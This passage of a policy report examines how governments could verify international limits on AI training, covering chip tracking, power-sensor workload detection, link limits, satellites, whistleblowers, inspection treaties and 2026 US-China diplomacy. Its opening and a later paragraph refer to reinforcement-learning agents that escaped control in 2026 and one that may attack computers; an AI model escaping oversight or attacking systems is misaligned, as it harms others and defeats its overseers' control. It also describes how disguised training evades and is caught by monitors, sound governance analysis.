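Whether the hearing should come before or after the stop probably also depends on the type of training. A model in pretraining only predicts text, so the government can usually wait for a hearing before stopping the run. An agent in reinforcement learning may already be attacking someone's computers, and even an order without notice would be slow. The verifier could take 72 hours just to alert the Secretary, whereas OpenAI allegedly took about two hours to stop the run after the September escape. In a case like that, the developer's staff have to stop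 the run, and a government order can only prevent a restart.

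## How could countries check each other's training runs?

An American order can stop Larkfield's run in Texas but not a rival's run abroad. If two governments agreed that neither country would train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, each would want evidence that the other was complying. A government that wanted to cheat could enlist its developers, cloud companies and chip suppliers, so the other side couldn't take any of their records on trust.

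Two long surveys cover most of the ideas for getting this evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on breaking an agreement. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have called for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 interviews with experts. RAND, a research organisation, released it as a working paper before formal peer review.

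### Declared and undeclared computing

In the approach Baker and colleagues describe, each country declares its large data centres and what it used them for. Inspectors then have two tasks. They check that the declared work happened and was within the rules, and they look for large-scale work the country left out, either at a declared data centre or a hidden one.

Suppose the United States declares that Larkfield used its 30,000 chips in Texas to answer customers' questions all spring. Inspectors might confirm every detail and still know nothing about another 30,000 chips in a warehouse in Nevada. A country that wanted to cheat would use the chips that were watched less closely, so excellent checks in Texas add little if nobody is looking for hidden chips elsewhere.

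### How much hardware does a run need?

The number of chips depends on the size of the run, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chip actually achieves (its utilisation) and the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

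Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 6 megawatts (MW) of power, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment. The table uses that figure.

| Length of run | Chips needed | Power | Chips needed if each is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 116 MW | 48,000 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 39 MW | 16,000 |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 19 MW | 8,000 |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 9.5 MW | 4,000 |

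Faster chips make a site smaller but reduce its power use only if they also do more work per watt. Spreading the training over a longer period reduces power use more reliably. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW and might miss smaller ones. The one-year run would need slightly less power than that.

A stricter limit is much harder to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size needs only about 320 chips and 0.4 MW. The draft would therefore also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take nearly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

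### How ready are the mechanisms?

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each mechanism was and how long it would take to develop, starting from November 2024.

| Mechanism | What it mainly checks | Feasibility and development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Undeclared chips | High; under 1 year |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Missing chips | High; under 1 year |
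| Joint monitoring of doors and perimeters | Chips entering or leaving | High; under 2 years |
| Seals and other signs of tampering | Altered chips | High; 1 to 5 years |
| Comparing power use with a recorded baseline | Declared work | High; under 2 years |
| Limits on links between chips | Large runs at declared sites | High; under 1 year |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Declared work | Medium; 1 to 5 years |
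| Secure processor attached to each chip | Declared work | Medium; 2 to 5 years |
| Chips that report their own location | Undeclared chips | High; 2 to 4 years |
| Satellite images | Undeclared sites | High; under 1 year |

A feasible mechanism isn't necessarily hard to fool. Scher and Thiergart, for example, rate satellite images as highly feasible but don't expect them to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

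### Tracking the chips

Both surveys express more confidence in tracking chips than in searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, most of which contain no AI chips. Under a tracking system, the factory would record each chip's serial number, and every later owner would report the chip's location until it was destroyed. Inspectors would visit the factories to check that no chips left unrecorded.

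This works best for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The 90-day run needs about 0.16% of the world's chips, so even a register that covered 99% of them would miss enough chips for six such runs.

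Inspectors can check the declared chips without counting them all. Suppose a country registers 2 million chips and has secretly moved 32,000 of them. If inspectors choose 200 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 96% chance of picking at least one that is missing. But the country could present fake chips with copied serial numbers, so inspectors would need identifiers that are hard to forge. They also wouldn't detect chips that were never registered.

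Between visits, cameras can watch the racks and exits, and seals can show whether someone has opened a cabinet. Their main purpose is to stop a country from moving chips or disconnecting other monitoring equipment unnoticed. Neither cameras nor seals reveal what a chip is calculating.

The surveys rate these simple measures differently. Scher and Thiergart would rely on inspections and cameras if countries needed an agreement soon, because the more technical methods are years away. Baker and colleagues see cameras and inspections for hidden sites as supplements that a determined state could get around. Their proposals are closer than this suggests, because Baker and colleagues would also send inspectors to check random samples of chips throughout the chips' lives.

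### Rerunning samples of declared work

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out how they were used. Suppose Larkfield declares a permitted training run. It would save checkpoints at regular intervals and keep the training data, the code and every setting needed to repeat the run. Inspectors would choose stretches of the run at random. For each one, a separate computer would load the checkpoint from the start of the stretch, repeat the training and compare the result with Larkfield's next checkpoint.

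If Larkfield split its record into 1,000 stretches and 5% of them were false, rerunning 60 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of choosing at least one false stretch. This would take 6% of the original run's computing, or about $8 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP at the price assumed earlier.

The separate computer has to satisfy both countries. Larkfield's government would fear that inspectors might steal the model, and the inspectors would fear that someone had rigged the machine. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and run the chips, while the inspected country guards the room and controls what leaves it. Ideally, the only information to leave would be whether the record matched. Building such a centre is difficult because it would have to withstand both countries' intelligence agencies.

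Reruns also may not match the original exactly, so inspectors have to accept a close match, and a false record might be close enough to pass. Baker and colleagues list better tests for false records as an unsolved problem.

Even a perfect rerun confirms only the work that Larkfield declared. Inspectors have to add up all the computing the chips did to find out whether they did anything else.

### Accounting for the rest of the computing

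Power sensors on the chips can show roughly how much work the chips did. Inspectors could then subtract the declared work to see how much is unaccounted for. They would also be suspicious if the declared work seemed unusually slow, since the chips might have been doing something else at the same time.

The inspectors' margin of error matters more as a country's stock of chips grows. A country with 400,000 chips could do about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 90% of that, the remaining 10% would still be enough for a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP. At a single site with 32,000 chips, 10% of the computation possible in 90 days would be only 10^25 FLOP.

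Even honest developers would have some computation that is hard to account for, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors would have to decide whether the extra 0.5 × 10^25 was really repetition.

The easiest claim to check is that a data centre is off. A site drawing no power from the grid or its own generators is not training anything. Such a shutdown could be useful in an emergency, but it would also cut off Larkfield's customers.

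Network monitoring gives inspectors a second way to look for undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time and a digital fingerprint for all data entering or leaving a data centre. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that changes if the data changes. The country might later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. Inspectors would not need to read the traffic when recording it, which helps protect secrets.

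Taps between individual chips would reveal more than taps at the edge of the building, but Baker and colleagues think chip-level taps would require redesigning some of the hardware around the chips. Inspectors would also need the decryption keys for any encrypted traffic they wanted to analyse.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors would learn a lot from a sensor that could detect whether a chip was training a model or just running one. The two are hard to distinguish because both consist mostly of the same arithmetic, although training also adjusts the model's parameters.

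In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether a chip's electricity supply shows what type of work it is doing. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as it trained 17 models, ran them and did other work. Their software identified the type of work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training.

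The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways. Detection software still caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not seen the disguise before. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a check for parameter updates raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those speeds, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 45,000 to 105,000 chips instead of 32,000, which would make it easier to find in other ways.

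Chips already report their own power use and temperature, and other researchers achieved similar accuracy with those readings on nine types of chip. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls the software can forge the readings. Inspectors would need their own sensors on the machines, and probably a permanent presence at the site.

Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors record the power use of permitted work and later investigate anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor based on this idea on one H200 GPU in November. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

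That is an excellent result for one chip, but 32,000 chips with the same false alarm rate would produce about one false alarm every second. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, but neither experiment tested this.

The monitor's main weakness is its baseline recording. A recording that left out some permitted work usually caused constant alarms, which would alert inspectors to the problem. But if the recording contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training later. Inspectors would therefore need to know exactly what the chip was doing during the recording, which might require temporary access to the code. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator who kept adjusting a disguise in response to it.

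Both experiments used fine-tuning. Their detection rates may not hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating attempts, because that looks more like ordinary use. This matters because the agents that escaped in 2026 came from reinforcement learning or from tests.

Baker and colleagues consider this kind of sorting too coarse to verify compliance on its own. Inspectors could know that Larkfield is training something without knowing which model it is or whether the run is over the limit. The 2026 results make sorting look more useful than it did when Baker and colleagues wrote, but don't address that objection.

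### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could worry less about what each chip was doing if the chips couldn't work together on a large training run. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange information about how to change the model's parameters, whereas when a model answers questions, a small group of chips can handle each request and send out only text.

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment, and cameras would show whether anyone changed them. The inspectors would not need to see any code. At the speed assumed above, one group of 128 chips would take about 62 years to do 10^26 FLOP.

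They consider link limits one of the most promising options if countries need verification soon. Baker and colleagues' survey does not include them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals. Link limits have drawbacks, since models that handle images or video need faster connections than models that handle text. The limits would also do less to enforce a lower threshold, because one group could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

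### Features built into chips

In principle, a chip could provide better evidence than any outside sensor. It could run only approved system software and sign a record of the code and data that produced each model. Larkfield could then prove how it trained a model without showing inspectors the model itself.

Baker and colleagues think features built into chips would give the clearest view of what the chips do, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2024, researchers found 55 flaws in the relevant security technologies of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A country might also suspect that a chip designed or made by its rival had a secret weakness.

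Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about attaching a separate secure processor to each AI chip. A sealed box would hold both and destroy the chip if anyone broke in. The processor could be much simpler than the AI chip, so both countries could examine its design. Technicians could also add it to chips already in use.

A secure chip could also help prove its location. A server at a known place would send it a message, and the chip would sign a reply with a secret key. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrived within 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from another machine.

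Some proposals would prevent a run from starting until several parties had approved it cryptographically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of this. Its open questions include who would hold the keys and what would happen if one party didn't respond.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Cooling equipment is the best clue that a building is a data centre, but it doesn't prove that the computers inside use AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW, so inspectors would have many sites to rule out. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw only about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

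Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find sites that held 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only for large, visible sites, so governments with spies and better satellites could presumably find more. But governments would also have to look for sites that somebody was trying to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail as the limit on training got lower. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. Tracking chips from the factory depends much less on the size of the site, which is a good reason to start before more chips go unaccounted for.

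Hidden sites still need workers, who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many construction and maintenance workers. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%, compared with 26% for 30 people. A state would choose people it trusted and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower.

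A formal programme could help whistleblowers expose false declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can spot a lie. They also suggest letting employees meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder to single out whoever reported something. The programme could also offer rewards and anonymity. Inspectors could interview staff who had not come forward and compare their answers. Both surveys consider whistleblower programmes among the most practical options because they need no new technology, though Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The number of potential witnesses may also fall as AI does more of the work.

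Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other country's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. However, a government may not want to reveal its sources, which makes its evidence harder for other countries to check.

### Why compute limits weaken over time

Checking is easier if a large run has to take place in one data centre. In distributed training, several sites train the same model and exchange updates over long distances. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and researchers were finding ways for sites to communicate less often.

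Distributing a training run across many sites weakens several ways of checking it. Each site can be small enough for satellites to miss, and a country might wrongly exempt it from inspection because it couldn't hold a large run alone. Training methods that need less communication also make limits on network links between sites less effective. Scher and Thiergart expect distribution to make training more expensive, but think a state determined to break an agreement would accept a cost increase of perhaps 30%. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips, or even hundreds. Chip registers and whistleblowing are less affected, because a distributed run still needs the same number of chips and probably involves more people.

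Better algorithms create a different problem, because they can allow a run within the limit to produce a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A 90-day run would then need 3,600 chips instead of 32,000. If the work chips do per watt also kept growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year, as Scher and Thiergart report, the run's power use would fall from 39 MW to less than 2 MW.

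Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to monitor many more sites and organisations, including some that pose little danger. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, a restriction that would be even harder to verify because such research needs less equipment than a large training run.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. Better algorithms are less of a problem for that purpose, because if everyone has them, whoever uses the most computing will probably still have the most capable model, and the largest runs will still be the easiest to find.

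## Whose consent does an international inspection need?

Most of these checks need foreign inspectors on site at some point. Before they could enter Larkfield's data centre in Texas, the United States would have to accept inspections by treaty, and American law would have to let the inspectors onto private property. Larkfield has no vote on the treaty and only a limited say over the inspectors' entry. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have dealt with both requirements for decades.

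### What a state agrees to

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its routine inspections cover plants that a country has declared because they handle chemicals that could be used in weapons. A member can also ask the treaty's organisation for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused country must permit a challenge inspection and give inspectors access to the site, but only to establish facts about the suspected violation. The country has a right and a duty to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex to the convention, allows only specially designated inspectors to carry out these inspections. The annex is as binding on members as the main text, according to the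 US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

The accused country can't block the visit. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can block it only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. If the United States joined an AI treaty with the same rule, it would be consenting in advance to such inspections, and China could later demand to see a Nevada warehouse that it suspected held 30,000 undeclared chips.

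No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after the chemical attack in Douma. The procedure may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work in a crisis.

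### What the law at home requires

A treaty doesn't necessarily oblige a warehouse's owner to admit inspectors. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty may have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry it out. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), it refused to let an international agreement override constitutional rights. The US government can therefore promise access to private property, but that access must comply with the Fourth Amendment.

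Congress passed a law governing international inspections in 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant, and the type of warrant depends on the type of inspection.

The government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. A judge must promptly issue one if the government shows, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the organisation chose the plant by the agreed procedure. For some plants, software makes the choice at random, weighted to spread inspections fairly between regions and to reflect what the organisation knows about each site.

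A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, based on probable cause that someone has violated the American law. The government must give the judge the evidence that the accusing country supplied. If China had learned about the Nevada warehouse from an intercepted phone call, it might refuse to share the recording, and the judge might then refuse the warrant.

The treaty requires a country to allow the greatest degree of access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on searches and property. If the country gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. In Nevada, the government might obtain the warehouse's electricity bills from the power company. The Fourth Amendment protects those bills much less strongly than it protects the building.

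Once a judge has issued a warrant, anyone who wilfully refuses entry breaks the law. But the statute lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Article IX lets a country protect sensitive sites during a challenge inspection but not refuse the inspection outright, so a president who used this power would probably put the United States in breach of the treaty. Other countries could copy the exception, and many governments would regard their most advanced AI data centres as vital to national security.

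Congress could use the 1998 law as a model for AI, with some changes. The law doesn't let inspections extend to research data unless the treaty requires it, and research data could include Larkfield's reward code and most of its training logs. An AI treaty would therefore have to name those records. Congress would also have to make undeclared training runs illegal under American law, so that a judge could find probable cause of a violation. The ban on sending chemical samples abroad for analysis would be easier to adapt, as a rule that checkpoints must stay in the country.

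A more basic weakness of the 1998 procedure is that the American government has to request the warrant. If the government itself were behind the Nevada run, it might not try very hard to get one, and China's only recourse would be to complain to the other members.

### Managed access

Under managed access, the inspected site can protect its secrets but must still answer the inspectors' question. At a chemical plant, staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms at random to inspect, or limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present.

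Logging off the computers would defeat an AI inspection, because most of the evidence is on them. The other techniques would work better. Inspectors could choose random parts of a declared training run to be repeated and learn only whether the results matched, much like testing a sample for a listed chemical. They could also count the chips in a room without seeing what the chips were doing.

Timing is a bigger problem. A country can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into the site, though they can watch the exits much sooner. Inspectors who wait that long could still find 30,000 chips, but Larkfield could finish a fine-tuning run and delete its logs in an afternoon.

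The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* allows a facility agreement to replace the standard American procedure at a particular site. A similar agreement for Larkfield's data centre could settle, before any crisis, which records inspectors would see and on whose computers.

### How nuclear inspections differ

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires its other members to accept safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies these safeguards under three main kinds of agreement.

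| Agreement | Who accepts it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | NPT members without nuclear weapons, which must have one | All nuclear material in the country, checked mainly at declared sites |
| Additional Protocol | Countries that choose to, now more than 140 | More information, and access to other places, usually at 24 hours' notice |
| Voluntary offer | The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | Sites the agency selects from a list the country draws up |

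The Additional Protocol exists largely because of Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors found only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 the agency has offered countries a model protocol that lets it look for undeclared material. AI inspectors would face the same problem if they could visit only the data centres a country had listed.

The voluntary offers would be the worst part of the nuclear system to copy in an AI treaty, because they let the most heavily armed countries choose what the agency may see. Under the same arrangement, an AI treaty would apply its lightest checks to the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

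The arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better model, because each side accepted the same intrusion. Scher and colleagues note that START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under an earlier missile treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a private contractor's plant in Utah. But that contractor had good reason to cooperate because it made missiles for the American government, whereas Larkfield might have no government contract to lose.

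### Does inspection violate sovereignty?

A government that opposes inspections might argue as follows:

1. Only a state may exercise public power within its own territory.
2. Foreign inspectors who enter buildings and demand records exercise public power there.
3. A state that lets them do so gives up part of its sovereignty.
4. A state should never give up part of its sovereignty.

It should therefore refuse all international inspections.

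The first premise is roughly the ordinary rule of international law, except that a state can give permission. The second is true of some inspections but less true of chemical inspections in the United States, where American officials accompany the inspectors and an American judge issues the warrant.

The usual reply rejects the third premise. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles kept the canal open to ships of countries at peace with Germany. Germany argued that, as a neutral country, it had a sovereign right to refuse. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against it in 1923 and called the right to make international commitments "an attribute of State sovereignty". On this view, a state that accepts inspections is using its sovereignty, much as Larkfield uses its freedom when it signs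 a contract.

The reply is convincing for a treaty that a government chose freely and can leave. It is less relevant to whether signing is wise. A government may reasonably decide that inspectors would learn too much, or that its rival would cheat anyway. But the fourth premise would rule out nearly every treaty, because most restrict what a government may do at home.

### Withdrawal and compulsion

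If consent justifies inspection, a state can presumably end inspections by withdrawing its consent. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, shortly after expelling IAEA inspectors. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that only one day remained, because it had suspended its 1993 notice just before that notice took effect. Other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, which did not end its nuclear programme.

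The freedom to leave a treaty supports the reply about sovereignty, but it lets a country end inspections just when others most need them. Three months' notice would be far too short for AI. Larkfield's training run needs 96 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If the United States belonged to a treaty with that limit and gave 90 days' notice on the day the run started, it would leave the treaty six days before the run reached the limit.

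Iraq's case was different because the Security Council imposed inspections after the Gulf War. Iraq protested but accepted the terms, and the inspectors found and destroyed much of its weapons programme. Iraqi forces repeatedly obstructed them and once held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days. In 1998 the inspectors left shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for failing to cooperate.

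Iraq didn't freely agree to inspections in 1991. Defenders of the inspections can point to an earlier agreement, since every country that joins the UN promises to carry out the Security Council's decisions. That consent is thin, because Iraq could hardly have foreseen in 1945 what it would have to accept. Imposing inspections this way also wouldn't work against the countries that matter most for AI, the United States and China, because each can veto the Council's decisions.

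### Can a company invite foreign inspectors itself?

The UK's AI Security Institute tests American models by agreement with their developers, so a company can admit a foreign government's evaluators without a treaty. The company can consent to inspection of its own premises and trade secrets, but it can't waive its government's rules on what foreigners may see.

Export control is the main limit, since it can apply even when a foreigner sees the technology inside the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how quickly restrictions can change. If Larkfield received a similar order, it would have to lock out British evaluators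 the same day, regardless of its contract with them.

Deeper access probably increases the risk, because evaluators who read the training code might receive technology that needs a licence. The access most useful for checking Larkfield's claims about training is therefore also the most likely to need US government approval.

Secrecy law can apply even to information that a company produced itself. Scher and colleagues explain that under the Atomic Energy Act, most information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists. If an evaluation showed that Larkfield's model could help design a warhead, the company probably couldn't share the transcript with a foreign official without the government's approval.

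A Chinese developer would have similar problems. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. This rule arguably doesn't cover an American testing institute, but few companies would want to argue that against their own government.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Larkfield plans to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, which is 200 times the second limit.

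Under the proposed treaty, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site. Sixteen H100 chips running at their full rated speed would reach the lower figure in about a week. The developer's country would have to report the run in advance, with all the training code and data, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. The inspectors couldn't take any data away, but the treaty's technical body could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

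An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions. All members would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, and would update their registers at least every 90 days. Inspectors could interview AI researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

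Under the draft's rule on challenge inspections, a country would have to grant access within 24 hours and could face up to 20 inspections a year, but the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. If China asked to inspect a warehouse in Nevada, the United States could block the request by voting no. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, and the accused country has no vote. The draft relies on each side's intelligence agencies to make up for this weakness, but they can't open a locked warehouse. Taking away the accused country's vote would be an easy improvement.

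Smaller countries would also give up much more under the draft than the two leading ones. A French developer would need American and Chinese approval for a run of 10^23 FLOP in Paris, and the Executive Council could amend the treaty without France's agreement. The reply that joining a treaty is an exercise of sovereignty is much less persuasive when two other governments can rewrite the treaty later.

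### Enforcement and withdrawal

If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, against anyone developing superintelligence. They would have to state publicly what they were targeting and when they would stop. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate.

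The draft justifies such strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, which is doubtful. The Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack. A treaty also can't override the Charter. The draft would allow strikes on countries that never joined too, and the argument from consent can't justify those. The threat is hardly credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons.

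A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to ship its large groups of chips abroad or destroy them. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. Removing the chips would in principle solve the North Korean problem, since a country without chips can't quickly start a large training run. It would also be expensive. If the American government had to take Northmere's 30,000 chips, it would owe the company about $900 million at $30,000 each.

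A country determined to leave could keep its chips anyway. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as letting the United States and China install switches that could permanently disable each other's chips. Either government might worry that the other would use the switch in an unrelated dispute, or that a hacker would trigger it.

### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues concede that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, but they think the present course is worse, because whoever builds superintelligence first could gain enormous power. They add that governments already monitor nuclear plants and restrict some research. Their comparison with the present course is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. The draft's safeguards for individuals are weak, because a researcher's own government could sit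 in on interviews.

Another objection is that governments should wait until a model is clearly dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, and that the number of chips to track grows in the meantime. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used it, which is harder than spotting a large training run. Their reply seems right, though it supports preparing inspections early more strongly than it supports a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP.

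The draft can also look too lenient, because countries would keep their chips and could break out of the agreement quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, and propose starting with smaller measures to build confidence.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have taken a few of those smaller measures. In late September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the U.S. government calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on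 training.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would raise few of the legal problems that inspections do, because countries can compare testing methods without letting each other see a model.

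Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). At the regional summit there, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

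That promise is meaningful, but it concerns how armies use AI, not how companies train it. Published accounts of the meeting describe no way to check that either side keeps the promise. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the meeting that the two sides had yet to settle the details of the incident channel.

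Competition over chips makes inspections harder to negotiate. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as its main protection has little reason to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

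United Nations discussions include many more countries but have less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research for governments and has no right to enter a data centre or demand a developer's records. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it couldn't examine the promise Bessent described.
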